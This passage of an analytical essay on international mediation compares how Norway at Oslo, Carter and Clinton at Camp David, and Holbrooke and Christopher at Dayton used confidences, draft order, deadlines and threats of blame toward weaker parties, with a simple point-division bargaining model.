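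But Holst also conveyed a Palestinian objection plainly in the memo. Abu Ala understood Israel to be demanding control over internal security even in the autonomous areas, with the Palestinian police under Israeli authority, and Holst reported that this was "not acceptable". He added that Abu Ala accepted Israeli responsibility for external security. The signed declaration roughly followed this distinction between internal and external security. Holst's memo may have helped the PLO here, though Abu Ala had presumably made the same objection to the Israelis himself.

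Another document, a memorandum by Rød-Larsen, may correct Waage on a smaller point. She wrote that after May 1993 Norway obeyed an Israeli request to stop telling Washington about the talks, and even misled its American ally. According to Teige's newsletter article *Rød-Larsen's Secret Briefings* (2026), Rød-Larsen wrote in the memorandum that Norwegians used a telephone at the US embassy in Oslo to brief Washington while the talks were secret. If those briefings continued into the summer, Norway was less obedient to Israel than Waage believed, but if they stopped in May, the memorandum is consistent with her account.

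The collection also includes minutes and annotated drafts, which researchers could use to test her larger claims. The drafts may show whether the Norwegians proposed any changes in the PLO's favor. If the minutes show that Holst told Arafat where Peres or Rabin might give way, they would contradict her finding that the Norwegians passed such information in only one direction.

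## Camp David in 1978 and 2000: private promises and public blame

Norway had almost nothing to threaten or promise at Oslo, whereas the United States had a great deal at Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland where it twice mediated between Israel and an Arab leader. In September 1978 President Jimmy Carter spent 13 days there with Anwar Sadat, the president of Egypt, and Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister. Their agreements led to a peace treaty six months later. In July 2000 President Bill Clinton brought Yasser Arafat and a later Israeli prime minister, Ehud Barak, there for two weeks, but they reached no agreement.

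Egypt was the weaker side in 1978. Israel had held the Sinai peninsula since 1967 and would keep it if the talks failed. Sadat had broken with the Soviet Union, Egypt's former arms supplier, and had angered most Arab governments by visiting Jerusalem in November 1977. Israel depended on the United States for arms, and Egypt depended on it for a way to get Sinai back. Before the summit, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wrote that Sadat "cannot afford a failure and knows it", according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Camp David Negotiations*. He advised Carter to get more substance out of Begin and to talk Sadat out of insisting that Israel expressly promise a complete withdrawal and autonomy for the Palestinians.

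### Sadat's private concessions

On September 6, the second day, Sadat showed Carter a tough Egyptian proposal that he was about to present to Begin. He also gave Carter three typewritten pages of concessions he was prepared to make, according to the Office of the Historian's *Draft Summary of Meetings*, an annotated chronology from the US diplomatic record. The Center for Israel Education (2018) explains that Sadat trusted Carter to press the Israelis at his own discretion. In an oral history interview for ADST, Samuel Lewis, the American ambassador to Israel, called this a brilliant strategy that flattered Carter and made him feel responsible for Egypt's interests.

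It was also risky. In the earlier example of two sides dividing 100 points, suppose B tells the mediator that it will accept anything above 15, and the mediator believes it. A mediator that wants only an agreement will then ask B for all 25 points and A for none. Both sides are certain to accept the resulting terms, which are 80 to 20 in A's favor. B's average result rises from about 18 points to 20, because it no longer risks a breakdown, but A's rises from about 63 to 80. A mediator that cared only about B would instead ask A for 7.5 points, accept a 37.5% risk of failure, and raise B's average to about 23.

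Sadat was counting on a mediator of the second kind. He had told Hermann Eilts, the American ambassador to Egypt, that he wanted a confrontation with the Israelis and needed Carter's help with it. He had some reason to expect that help. William Quandt, who worked for Carter on the National Security Council, recalls in The Cairo Review's *Witnesses of Peace* that Carter was closer to Egypt's position than to Israel's on borders, East Jerusalem and the West Bank, and that Begin knew it. In Kydd's model, a party believes advice to concede when it comes from a friend, so Carter's sympathy also put him in a good position to persuade Sadat to concede. Carter later wrote that "Sadat seemed to trust me too much, and Begin not enough", as quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

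At Oslo, the Norwegians told Israel where Arafat might yield, and nothing suggests he had asked them to. At Camp David, however, Sadat had authorized Carter to use Sadat's concessions in negotiating with Begin, so Carter would not have betrayed him by revealing some of them. On September 7, Carter told the Israelis that the Egyptian paper contained Sadat's maximum demands, which they could probably have guessed.

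### Who saw the drafts first

Carter had hoped to let Sadat and Begin talk to each other. When Sadat presented his proposal, Begin complained that it read like a victor's terms for a defeated enemy. After three meetings, the last two bitter, the two leaders stopped negotiating face to face, and the Americans began to write the texts themselves.

On the afternoon of September 10, the Americans showed the Israelis a draft framework covering the whole conflict. The Israelis raised objections and suggested new wording in a second session that night, which lasted until three in the morning. The Americans revised the draft in response and showed it to Sadat later that morning. His foreign minister, Mohamed Ibrahim Kamel, told Secretary of State Cyrus Vance that it was a retreat from earlier American positions. Kamel said it contained no clear reference to withdrawal from Sinai and dealt inadequately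 with the Palestinians and the refugees. According to the Center for Israel Education, he also objected that it did not call Israeli settlements illegal. Vance replied that Carter would call them illegal in a speech.

For Sinai, Carter reversed the order and showed his draft to Egypt first. On September 12 he sketched an agreement on a yellow pad and took it to Sadat, who asked for only two changes. Carter promised that Sadat could check the typed version before the Israelis saw it. The next day Carter spent almost 11 hours, in two sessions, revising the general framework with one lawyer from each side, Osama el-Baz of Egypt and Aharon Barak, Israel's attorney general.

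Showing a draft to one side first gives that side a chance to remove what it dislikes before the other side knows it was there. Each side also got most of what it wanted on the subject where it saw the draft first, Egypt in Sinai and Israel in the West Bank. Other causes probably mattered more, mainly that each leader cared most about the subject on which he was consulted first. The Americans also rejected some of Israel's changes, and Vance kept a master copy showing which ones they had accepted.

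### The warnings to Sadat and Begin

The hardest problem in Sinai was the Israeli settlements, which stood on land that was legally Egypt's. Begin had told Brzezinski that his right hand would fall off before he agreed to dismantle a single one. Carter asked Egypt, the weaker side, to give way. According to Eilts, he tried until the last days to persuade Sadat to let the settlers stay under the protection of UN or even Egyptian forces.

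Sadat refused, and he decided to go home after Moshe Dayan, the Israeli foreign minister, told him that no Israeli government could give up the settlements. As a further reason for leaving, he told Vance on September 15 that if he signed an agreement with Carter and Begin did not, Israel could treat Egypt's concessions as the starting point for the next negotiation. According to the journalist Peter Baker's (2014) *Thirteen Days in September*, a review of Lawrence Wright's book about the summit, Carter hurried to Sadat's cabin and warned him that a walkout would end Egypt's relationship with America and probably Carter's presidency.

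The first part of the warning was a threat, because Carter himself would have decided what happened to the relationship. The second was an appeal to friendship. Carter recalled in his memoirs that he also answered Sadat's objection by promising that none of Egypt's proposals would stand if either side rejected any part of the agreement. Sadat agreed to stay until Sunday. It is uncertain which of these arguments persuaded him, and the American archives contain no official record of the conversation.

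Sadat's attempt to leave also changed what Carter asked of Begin. As Eilts remembered it, Carter now told Begin that nobody would understand why the conference had collapsed over Begin's insistence on staying in Sinai. Eilts was speaking ten years later and dated these events a day or two earlier than the official chronology does, so his wording may not be exact. But the threat of blame was plausible, because Carter had already asked Quandt to draft a speech announcing that the talks had failed.

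Carter also pressed Begin through the Israeli delegation. Lewis noticed that Sadat's advisers opposed concessions Sadat was willing to make, while Begin's were eager for a deal and urged him to accept one. Carter told Dayan privately that Begin was the obstacle to peace and asked for his help. On the night of September 16, Begin agreed to let the Knesset, Israel's parliament, decide whether to remove the Sinai settlements, with members free to vote as they wished. Egypt would not begin negotiating a treaty unless the Knesset voted in favor. The Knesset approved by 84 votes to 19, according to the Office of the Historian's *Transcript of a Telephone Conversation*.

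So Carter first pressed the side that could less easily refuse, and pressed the other only when the first was ready to leave. In the worked example, B's threat to leave is hard to believe because a breakdown would hurt B so much. A breakdown would have hurt Sadat too, but his threat was convincing when he packed his bags, partly because signing away part of Sinai would also have hurt him at home.

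### Sinai without the West Bank

Egypt had come to Camp David asking for Israeli withdrawal from the West Bank and Gaza as well as Sinai. On September 12 Dayan suggested separating Sinai from the other territories, and Vance told him this would not work. But that same afternoon Carter took Sadat the separate paper on Sinai and told him that they would have to postpone decisions on the West Bank's borders, the permanent status of its people and the future of Jerusalem.

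On the evening of September 15, Carter told Vice President Walter Mondale, in Sadat's presence, that he had "maximum flexibility on the West Bank and Gaza", provided the agreement protected Palestinian rights. In Sinai, he had to preserve Egyptian sovereignty and land. Sadat agreed with this summary. He had decided what he would give up, but he did so while Carter kept asking him for more flexibility on the West Bank and Gaza.

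The summit therefore produced two frameworks, a fairly precise one on Sinai and another on the West Bank and Gaza, which promised a self-governing Palestinian authority for a five-year transitional period. Israel's withdrawal from Sinai did not depend on the second framework, which Eilts says became vaguer over 18 drafts. Egypt took "autonomy" to mean a step toward self-determination, while in his view Israel took it to mean "a kind of bondage status".

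No Palestinians took part in the 1978 talks. The United States had promised Israel in 1975 not to deal with the PLO, and Carter hoped King Hussein of Jordan would join the talks later, but he never did. Kamel resigned in protest, and most of the Egyptian delegation stayed away from the signing, as a former member recalls in The Cairo Review's *No-Peace Solution*. According to Mahmood in *Sadat and Camp David Reappraised*, Hasan al-Tuhamy, a deputy prime minister who had come with Sadat, complained that the Americans had begun by declaring everything negotiable.

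### The disputed settlement freeze

The American draft of the West Bank framework required Israel to build no new settlements there during the negotiations. Begin objected on the night of September 16. In *Note Prepared by President Carter*, signed four days later, Carter wrote that he and Begin finally agreed on a text that Begin would put in a public letter. Israel would establish no new settlements "during the negotiations", and the parties would decide together about future ones. Carter thought it obvious that the phrase meant the negotiations over the West Bank and Gaza, which might take much longer than those over Sinai.

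Aharon Barak's notes, which the historian Kenneth Stein (2023) published in translation, contain almost the same text. But in them Carter only proposes it, and Begin says he will think it over and reply the next day. Earlier in the conversation Begin had called a freeze unacceptable and said he could not return home if he agreed to one. He had offered to limit new settlements for three months, the time allowed for the treaty with Egypt.

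Aharon Barak was respected for his honesty, but he edited his notes afterward, partly from memory, and was unsure about some of Begin's answer. Dayan blamed the confusion on whispering and side conversations. Lewis suggested in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Embassy in Israel to the Department of State* that Begin might have remembered correctly, might have been too exhausted to understand what he was accepting, or might have accepted it and then changed his mind. Quandt concluded that nobody will ever know exactly what happened.

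On Sunday morning, the last day of the talks, Carter told Sadat that Begin had agreed. That afternoon Aharon Barak brought Carter a substantially different text from Begin. Carter rejected it and read out his own version. He says Barak did not object. The leaders signed that night, although Carter and Begin had not agreed on a letter. In his note, Carter does not mention warning Sadat that the promise was in doubt.

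Lewis told Dayan that Sadat had agreed to sign because of Carter's version. An Israeli official replied that Sadat had since spoken publicly three times of a three-month freeze, so the longer one may have mattered less to Sadat than Lewis thought. But American diplomats had already told Arab governments to expect a long freeze, and Eilts believed a written promise might have won those governments over. In a late October letter published by the Office of the Historian, Begin told Carter that Israel would add several hundred families to existing settlements.

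Carter had also promised Sadat that the United States would publicly restate its view of Jerusalem. When Begin saw a draft letter on the last day, he was furious that it described East Jerusalem as occupied territory. Carter told the Israelis that he could not go back on his word. He kept the promise with a letter that referred to two earlier American statements at the United Nations without quoting them. Begin's anger thus weakened the wording of an American promise to Egypt but did not change the policy.

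### What Egypt and Israel received

Egypt recovered all of Sinai. Israel completed its withdrawal in April 1982, except from a strip of coast at Taba, which Egypt regained in 1989 after arbitration. In return, Egypt recognized Israel, opened the Suez Canal to Israeli ships and accepted limits on its forces in Sinai.

The United States made the exchange easier by helping Israel build two air bases in the Negev desert to replace those it gave up. In 1979 Congress approved about $3 billion for Israel, including $800 million in grants for the bases, and about $1.8 billion for Egypt. Most of the rest was loans for weapons. This aid also made both countries more dependent on the mediator, since each would need American arms and money for decades.

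Lewis thought Israel got a somewhat better deal than Egypt, and Eilts thought the Americans "gave away too much". On Sinai alone it's hard to agree with them, because Sadat got the land, the removal of the settlements and a new patron, none of which he would have had without a deal. Their complaint is more convincing for the West Bank, where Egypt was negotiating about other people's land and could accept a vague text.

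### Clinton's promises to Arafat

By 2000 the Oslo process had given the Palestinians limited self-rule but no state. Ehud Barak (no relation to Aharon Barak) had spent his first months as prime minister pursuing a deal with Syria. When that failed, he pressed Clinton to hold a summit to settle the whole conflict with the Palestinians at once.

Arafat didn't want to go to the 2000 summit. On June 15 he complained to Clinton that Israel had not honored earlier agreements. He told Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, that a summit could only blow up in the president's face. Robert Malley, who worked for Clinton on the negotiations, and Hussein Agha, who had long been involved in Palestinian affairs, described these exchanges in a 2001 essay in *The New York Review of Books*. By their account, Arafat asked for more preparatory talks and for an Israeli troop withdrawal that was already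 overdue, or at least an American guarantee of it if the summit failed. Clinton told him privately that he would support a "substantial" withdrawal in that case. He also promised not to blame the Palestinians for a failure, saying there would be "no finger-pointing."

The preparatory talks and the withdrawal did not happen. Earlier, with Barak's permission, Clinton had also told Arafat that Israel would hand over three villages near Jerusalem. Barak then backed out, and Clinton complained that Barak had made him a "false prophet". Like Carter with the settlement freeze, Clinton had passed on a promise that only Israel could keep.

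At a press conference on July 25, the day the summit ended, Clinton praised Barak's courage and vision. He said Barak had moved further from his initial position than Arafat had, particularly on Jerusalem. The wording was fairly mild, and he added that Arafat remained committed to peace, but nearly all listeners understood that he was blaming Arafat. Three days later he told Israeli television that he was reconsidering whether to move the American embassy to Jerusalem. Blaming Arafat penalized him and also rewarded Barak. Malley and Agha explain that Clinton's first thought after the summit was to help Barak, whose concessions had put his government in danger.

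Clinton's comparison was also a poor measure of who had been more reasonable, because a leader who opens close to his final position will seem to move less than one who opens far from it. Barak had first spoken of a Palestinian state on about 80% of the West Bank, and gradually went above 90%. Arafat began with the border of 1967, which would leave Israel 78% of the land west of the Jordan River, and he regarded that as the Palestinians' great concession.

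### Proposals that Israel saw first

At Camp David in 2000, the Americans followed what they called a "no-surprise" rule, under which they showed every idea to Israel before presenting it to the Palestinians. Miller (2020), who was on the American team, says in *Lost in the Woods* that this rule and Clinton's unwillingness to "jam" Barak destroyed any hope of effective mediation. On the fourth day the Americans gave Barak a paper, and he forced them to amend it. Miller thinks the summit was effectively over at that point.

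The rule let Barak limit what the Americans could propose. He hid his real limits even from Clinton, and invoked the rule when an American idea went too far for him. The Americans therefore often presented Israel's current position to Arafat as the most any Israeli leader could accept. When Arafat refused, Clinton got Barak to improve the terms a little and presented the result as final too. After a few rounds, the Palestinians had good reason to think that every American idea was really Israeli and that refusing it would produce a better one.

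Under the ideas put to Arafat, the Palestinians would have sovereignty over 91% of the West Bank and receive land from Israel equal to another 1%. They would have the Muslim and Christian quarters of Jerusalem's Old City, but only "permanent custodianship" of the Haram al-Sharif, the mosque compound that Jews call the Temple Mount. The only promise on refugees was a "satisfactory solution". Nobody put an Israeli offer in writing, and Barak refused to discuss substance with Arafat in person.

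To ease Barak's fear of leaks, the Americans also kept Arab governments out of the talks, although Miller believes Arafat could not have made any concession on Jerusalem without their support. This left the weaker side without allies on the issue where it most needed them, and Clinton's short telephone calls to Saudi and Egyptian leaders did little to help.

Yet Clinton did press Barak. When Barak retracted some of his positions during the summit, Clinton shouted that he could not take such terms to Arafat. He persuaded Barak to consider land swaps and Palestinian sovereignty in parts of East Jerusalem, both of which Barak had rejected. Barak complained that the Americans were closer to the Palestinians on substance. Arafat knew little of this, because Clinton pressed Israel in private and usually presented the results as the limit of what Israel could give.

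In *Why America Fails as Peacemaker in Middle East* (2005), Miller accuses himself and his colleagues of acting as Israel's lawyers, but he also accepts the case for giving Israel special treatment. Israel holds the land that the Arabs want, so nothing can happen without its trust. He argues that Carter, Kissinger and James Baker gained that trust while also advocating for the Arab side. In 2000, he says, the Americans asked what Israel would accept when they should have asked what both sides could accept.

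Carter had also shown the Israelis his general framework first, so prior clearance alone cannot explain why one summit succeeded and the other failed. The rule did more harm in 2000 because the Americans let Israel veto their proposals and had no text of their own. It may also have kept Arafat silent. Clinton told him that he had nothing to take back to Barak and begged him for something. Sadat had given Carter three pages of fallback positions, but Arafat could reasonably fear that anything he told Clinton would soon reach Barak. He may also have had no fallback he was willing to offer.

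### The argument over who was to blame

Veterans of Clinton's team split into two camps, according to The Forward's *Mideast Negotiator 'Not a Believer' Now*. Miller and Malley criticized how the administration had managed the talks, while Dennis Ross, who had led the team, was in the other camp. Ross replied to Malley and Agha in *Camp David* (2001), an exchange of letters. He said that much of their account was correct, but that it left out Arafat's mistakes and implied that only Barak had broken his commitments. He argued that Barak and the Americans had made tactical errors but were ready to do what an agreement required, and that Arafat was not. He recalled that Arafat had even denied that the ancient Jewish Temple stood in Jerusalem.

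Barak answered in an interview with the Israeli historian Benny Morris, which the same magazine published in June 2002. He said that Arafat had not negotiated at all, had rejected every proposal without making one of his own, and had then turned to violence. Barak and Morris later argued that the Palestinian leadership did not accept the legitimacy of a Jewish state, so no better offer or more skillful mediation would have produced peace. Malley and Agha (2002), in *Camp David and After*, responded that public opinion had become a target in the war.

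The two camps disagree more about Arafat's motives than about the events of July. Malley and Agha themselves say the Palestinians' principal failing was that they neither accepted the American ideas nor offered a specific alternative. They attribute this to Arafat's suspicion of a trap, quarrels within his delegation and hostility at home to the summit. If Barak and Morris are right about Arafat, pressure on Israel would not have saved the talks, but that would not justify the clearance rule or Clinton's broken promise. A mediator that expects one party to refuse any reasonable deal should not get that party to attend by promising not to blame it.

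Clinton's proposals of December 2000 provide some evidence for both sides of the argument. They offered the Palestinians 94 to 96% of the West Bank, additional land from Israel, and sovereignty over the Haram, and the Americans resisted Israel's attempts to weaken these terms. The Palestinians had therefore been right in July to doubt that Israel's offer was final. However, Arafat's response even to the December proposals was ambiguous. By then an uprising had begun and Clinton had less than a month left in office.

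### When a threat of blame works

Siniver distinguishes a threat to blame a party from a threat to leave, because a mediator that leaves abandons both sides, while one that publicly blames a party takes the side of the party it calls cooperative. A threat of blame also has to target one party at a time. If the mediator threatens both, each will see that it is desperate, and neither will have much reason to yield. Kofi Annan, the UN envoy to Syria in 2012, blamed the government, the rebels and the Security Council, and had to give up his mediation.

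Siniver drew his three conditions (a last resort, a credible threat and a weak target) from Baker's success in 1991 and from failed attempts under Presidents Obama and Trump. He mentions Camp David in 2000 only as an example of rival stories about blame, so that summit is a useful further test of the conditions.

Clinton roughly met the first condition. Barak had urged him to threaten Arafat with blame and worse relations, but the administration largely ignored the requests to "unmask" Arafat. Clinton gave his harshest warning, that failure would have consequences and end the peace process, near the end of the summit. This warning was less effective because the Americans had already called several proposals final and then improved them.

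Credibility is harder to assess. If Arafat believed Clinton's promise that there would be no finger-pointing, he had little reason to fear blame. If he thought from the start that Clinton and Barak meant to trap him, he expected blame for anything short of acceptance, so a counterproposal would have gained him nothing. Either way, the prospect of blame did not encourage him to bargain, which was what Clinton most needed from him.

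The third condition seems to fit, because the Palestinians were far weaker than Israel and relied on foreign aid and American diplomacy. But Siniver also observes that a party may gain support at home by defying a great power. Arafat was in more danger from being blamed at home for surrendering the Haram than from being blamed in Washington, and he had told the Americans that if he gave way they would be walking behind his coffin. Many Palestinians had opposed the summit, and a crowd welcomed him as a hero when he returned to Gaza.

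The PLO had yielded to the same kind of threat in 1991, when Baker wanted it to let Palestinians attend the Madrid conference. It was nearly bankrupt then, but Baker was also asking for much less. Siniver's conditions leave out the size of the concession, and a threat of blame that makes a party attend a meeting can be far too weak to make it give up a claim to Jerusalem.

Begin's case in 1978 supports this reading. Carter's warning came late, and Begin had reason to believe it. Most Israelis wanted peace with Egypt, as the Knesset vote confirmed, so Begin would have struggled to defend a failure over a few settlements in Sinai. He was weak on that issue even though Israel was the stronger side. On the West Bank, his supporters would have praised him for refusing, and Carter got only a promise that Begin denied making.

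### The two summits compared

Carter threatened Sadat with the loss of American friendship and Begin with public blame if the talks failed. The threat to Sadat was probably heavier, since Egypt had no other powerful friend. But Begin made the larger concession in Sinai, and Sadat's concessions mainly hurt the Palestinians. The simple accusation that the mediator pressed the weaker side at the table into concessions therefore describes 1978 poorly.

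A different version of the argument fits the 1978 summit better. Carter had wanted to help the Palestinians. He didn't need to threaten them, because neither framework required their consent, and he and Sadat could postpone Palestinian claims whenever those claims stood in the way of an agreement on Sinai. A mediator may get concessions most easily from parties who are absent from the talks, and measuring pressure on the delegations will not detect this.

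In 2000 the Palestinians were present and could refuse. Clinton pressed both leaders, and Barak moved a long way from his earlier positions, but the procedure favored Israel throughout. Israel saw the proposals first, Arafat went without Arab support, and after the summit only Arafat received public blame. The accusation of unequal treatment is well founded for this summit, but pressure on the weaker side did not produce an unfair agreement, because Arafat signed nothing.

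Sadat's success and Arafat's refusal also show how much depends on how a weak party expects the mediator to use its confidences. Carter could ask Sadat for more because Sadat thought Carter would use each concession to move Begin. Arafat did not trust Clinton in this way, and by breaking his promise not to blame him, Clinton made later Palestinian leaders less likely to accept a similar assurance.

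## Deadlines and threats to leave: Dayton 1995 and Darfur 2006

At Camp David in 2000, the Palestinians learned that refusing one "final" proposal usually brought a better one. Mediators set deadlines to keep parties from holding out in this way. While talks continue, a party can accept the terms, reject them or wait. A deadline limits how long the party can wait, and it then has to compare the terms with what it would have if the talks failed.

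In the earlier example of two sides dividing 100 points, suppose the mediator proposes 70 for A and 30 for B. If the talks end without agreement, A gets 60 points and B gets 15. Missing the deadline would therefore lose B half its proposed share and A only a seventh. But this difference depends on the terms as well as on B's weakness. If the mediator had proposed 80 to 20, A would have 20 points to lose and B only 5, so B could let the deadline pass more easily. A deadline puts little pressure on a weak party if the proposed terms are barely better for it than no agreement.

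The party also has to believe that the deadline is real. Suppose B expects that an extension would raise its share from 30 points to 40. It should then accept 30 only if it thinks there is at least a 40% chance that the talks will end. Every deadline that passes without consequences lowers that estimate. Mediators who badly want an agreement also struggle to convince anyone that they will leave, because leaving would mean they had failed.

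In 1995, American mediators threatened to close the talks on Bosnia, and all three participating presidents accepted the agreement. In the 2006 talks on Darfur, African, American and British officials pressed the parties to meet a series of deadlines, but only one of three rebel leaders signed.

### Bosnia before the talks

The Bosnian war began in April 1992, after Bosnia's Muslims (Bosniaks) and Croats declared independence from Yugoslavia over the objections of Bosnia's Serbs. Bosnian Serb forces soon held about 70% of the country. In 1994 the Contact Group (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Germany) proposed leaving them 49% and giving 51% to a federation of Bosniaks and Croats. The Bosnian Serb leaders refused.

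In late August 1995, after the shelling of a marketplace in Sarajevo, NATO began bombing Bosnian Serb military targets. Croatian and Bosniak troops were advancing in western Bosnia, and by mid-September the share of the country under Serb control was falling toward half.

Richard Holbrooke, the chief American negotiator, influenced how much territory the Bosnian Serbs lost in the 1995 Croat and Bosniak offensive. In the U.S. State Department's *Richard Holbrooke, Roberts Owen Interview* (1996), he recalled that most officials in Washington wanted him to stop the offensive early, but he wanted the Croats and Bosniaks to gain as much land as possible first. He asked them to stop when they were about 20 kilometers from Banja Luka, the largest Serb city in Bosnia. He feared that an attack would create 200,000 refugees, and he thought any settlement would return the city to the Serbs anyway. He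 also wanted Banja Luka to serve as a counterweight to Radovan Karadzic, the Bosnian Serb leader, whose base was the town of Pale. In 1996, with Karadzic still in power, Holbrooke wondered whether he had made a mistake.

Holbrooke also negotiated an end to the bombing in return for the lifting of the siege of Sarajevo, because the military had told him that NATO would run out of targets in two or three days. Bosnia's president, Alija Izetbegovic, was angry. According to Holbrooke in the U.S. State Department's *Richard Holbrooke, Chris Hill Interview* (1996), Izetbegovic would have accepted a few more days of shelling in Sarajevo to keep NATO involved.

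The Americans then had to persuade Izetbegovic to stop fighting. Tihomir Loza, a journalist who wrote a series on Dayton for the magazine Transitions, gives two versions of how they did so. In the first, Izetbegovic said in 2000 that the incoming American ambassador had warned him that the United States would bomb his troops, as it had bombed the Serbs, if they kept advancing on Banja Luka. Holbrooke denied that the United States had made any threats. In the second, Holbrooke introduced General Donald Kerrick to Izetbegovic as the finest military intelligence officer in the American government, and Kerrick told him that the Serbs were bringing up heavy weapons and that the Bosniaks might soon lose ground. Kerrick said later that the information was true and that Holbrooke had only presented it for maximum effect. In Kydd's terms, Izetbegovic had some reason to believe a warning from the country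 that had just bombed his enemies, although he knew how much the Americans wanted a ceasefire.

By late September the Bosnian Serbs were probably the weaker side, because they could expect to lose more land if the offensive resumed with Croatia's help. Izetbegovic's government was stronger than it had been for most of the war, but it still depended on NATO's aircraft and the Croatian army. In one meeting Croatia's president, Franjo Tudjman, shouted at Izetbegovic that the Croatian army had made 80% of the conquests. The Americans had helped weaken the Serbs and were now protecting them from further losses.

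### Three presidents on an air base

The talks opened on November 1, 1995, at an Air Force base near Dayton, Ohio. Slobodan Milosevic, the president of Serbia, negotiated for the Bosnian Serbs, who had authorized him to do so in August. Much of the evidence on what followed comes from the State Department, which began interviewing the main American participants in 1996, while their memories were fresh (Chollet and Freeman, *The Secret History of Dayton*, 2005). These interviews are better evidence of what the Americans intended than of how their pressure felt to the Bosniaks.

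Each president wanted something from the United States or its allies. Milosevic wanted an end to the economic sanctions on his country, Tudjman wanted acceptance in the West, and Izetbegovic wanted help keeping Bosnia together. But failure would not have hurt them equally. Loza finds it hard to see how Milosevic could have survived politically for long without a deal. Tudjman would have been disappointed but in no danger. Izetbegovic could have gone home without an immediate challenge to his leadership, though he knew he would gain little by fighting on without the Croats.

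After two weeks the talks were deadlocked over the map. According to a situation report released by the CIA (1995), the Bosniaks were still demanding the northern towns of Brcko or Doboj and the Serbs were still refusing. The Americans had also begun to mention economic benefits, which impressed the Bosnian prime minister, Haris Silajdzic.

Holbrooke asked Secretary of State Warren Christopher to visit on his way to Japan and to warn the parties that when he returned there would be "either closure or close down". Christopher did so on November 14. He was to come back on Friday and end the talks by Sunday, November 19, but the Americans let that deadline pass.

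Most of the large concessions in the following days came from Milosevic. The Bosniaks wanted a strip of land connecting Sarajevo to Gorazde, an eastern enclave that had survived a long siege. Kerrick (1995), in *Dayton SITREP #12*, reported that Milosevic offered a wider corridor "after four scotches", though it was still narrower than the Contact Group had proposed. No senior Bosniak was in the room that night. Loza writes that Kerrick and another American general, Wesley Clark, bargained on the Bosniaks' behalf.

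Milosevic then gave up Sarajevo. He first offered everything except Grbavica, a central neighborhood that Serb forces held. Christopher Hill, Holbrooke's deputy, told him that neither Izetbegovic nor the Americans would accept this. The next day Milosevic conceded Grbavica too and asked the Americans not to tell the Bosnian Serbs yet. Momcilo Krajisnik, the most senior Bosnian Serb at Dayton, came from one of the suburbs that Milosevic had given away, and he heard the news from an aide. The Bosnian Serbs, like the Palestinians in 1978, lost most on issues that someone else could concede for them.

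### The last night

These concessions left the Serbs with about 46% of the country, and Milosevic had promised them 49%. He told the mediators he would take anything, even swamps. He and Silajdzic traded land until about four in the morning on November 20 and shook hands on a deal, but Silajdzic had given away mostly land that the Croats held. The Croatian foreign minister, whom the Americans had woken to join the celebration, rejected the map at once, ending the agreement after 37 minutes. President Clinton then telephoned Tudjman, who agreed to give up some of the land.

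Izetbegovic still hesitated. In the U.S. State Department's *Warren Christopher Interview* (1996), Christopher recalled a "very difficult late-night meeting" in which he lost patience because he thought the Americans had already obtained everything Izetbegovic had asked for. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Balkan Accord*, the United States would close the talks unless the three sides agreed by 10:45 that night. Earlier in the day, the Americans had piled their luggage where every delegation could see it. During that final week, Christopher had also warned Izetbegovic that Clinton would not help his government if it blocked a reasonable settlement.

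This warning was more serious than the deadline. All three presidents would have gone home if the talks had closed, but only Izetbegovic was counting on American support if the war resumed. By threatening to withdraw that support, Christopher made leaving without a deal worse for Izetbegovic and might have made his government the weaker side again.

Izetbegovic agreed, but later that night he sent word that he also wanted better terms on Brcko. Before the war, Bosniaks were the largest group in the town, at 44% of the population, and Serbs made up 20%. Serb forces had expelled most of the Bosniaks and Croats because the town stood on the narrow strip of land joining the two halves of Serb territory. The Americans thought the parties had settled the matter in the Serbs' favor and expected Izetbegovic's demand to end the talks.

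Milosevic complained that the United States was letting Bosnia push it around. He proposed that he and Tudjman sign without Izetbegovic, but Tudjman rejected the idea, and Christopher ruled it out as an improper way to pressure Izetbegovic. On the morning of November 21, Milosevic offered to let international arbitrators decide who would govern Brcko. Farrand (2025), in *Compromise and Creative Diplomacy at Dayton*, thinks the idea may have been Christopher's, but Christopher did not know whose it was, and Loza credits Tudjman with suggesting it to Milosevic after someone in Izetbegovic's camp had raised it.

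Christopher had aimed his ultimatum mainly at Izetbegovic, but Milosevic made the last concession. Izetbegovic missed the deadline and got more than he would have by meeting it. In 1999 the arbitrators took Brcko out of exclusive Serb control and made it a self-governing district. The deadline seems to have mainly put pressure on Milosevic, who needed an agreement most. But Izetbegovic could not have known that Milosevic would yield, and Christopher had already told Clinton that the talks might fail.

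### Foreign fighters and Iran

The settlement also required Izetbegovic to give up some of his other allies. Iran had sent his government weapons and trainers during the war, and Muslim volunteers from abroad had fought in his army. The military annex of the Dayton agreement gave all foreign forces, expressly including trainers and volunteers, 30 days to leave. The United States promised to help arm and train the army of the Bosniak-Croat federation, but only if the Bosnian government ended its military and intelligence ties with Iran.

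Christopher did not mention these demands when he described his arguments with Izetbegovic, so they probably did little to delay the agreement. Most of the pressure came in 1996, when the United States held back the military program until Clinton certified that Bosnia had complied. The Americans had security reasons for the demands, since their troops were about to serve in Bosnia. But the demands also left Izetbegovic with fewer other sources of support if he later disagreed with Washington.

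### "An unjust peace"

When Christopher and Holbrooke brought Izetbegovic the offer of arbitration, he was silent for a long time. Then he said that "it is an unjust peace" and that his people needed peace. At the ceremony that afternoon, he told his people that it might not be a just peace but was more just than continuing the war. He first compared the agreement with what he thought his people deserved, then with what they would have had without it.

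Critics of the Dayton agreement have emphasized its injustice. An article in Responsible Statecraft argues that the agreement amounted to partition because it gave the Serb entity, Republika Srpska, almost complete autonomy and the right to special ties with Serbia. The Clinton administration had resisted such concessions until 1995.

Before Dayton, according to Loza, the Americans usually showed new drafts to the Bosniaks first and included their proposals, partly because Congress sympathized with the Bosniaks. But in serious disagreements, especially over points they considered minor, the Americans tended to press the Bosniaks rather than Milosevic. In September, for example, Izetbegovic agreed by telephone to drop a promise of "direct" elections from a statement of principles. His foreign minister, Muhamed Sacirbey, then tried to withdraw from the deal. Christopher held Izetbegovic to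 his word, and Sacirbey settled for permission to say in a speech that Sarajevo would be undivided, which Western governments had already said.

A theory of "muscular mediation", which builds on Zartman's work, explains why a mediator might press the side it had been helping. The mediator drafts a compromise and weakens the stronger side until that side accepts it. This makes the weaker side more confident and less willing to compromise, so the mediator then threatens to abandon it. The events of 1995 fit this sequence well. On this account, NATO's help had given Izetbegovic a reason to hold out, so Christopher threatened him.

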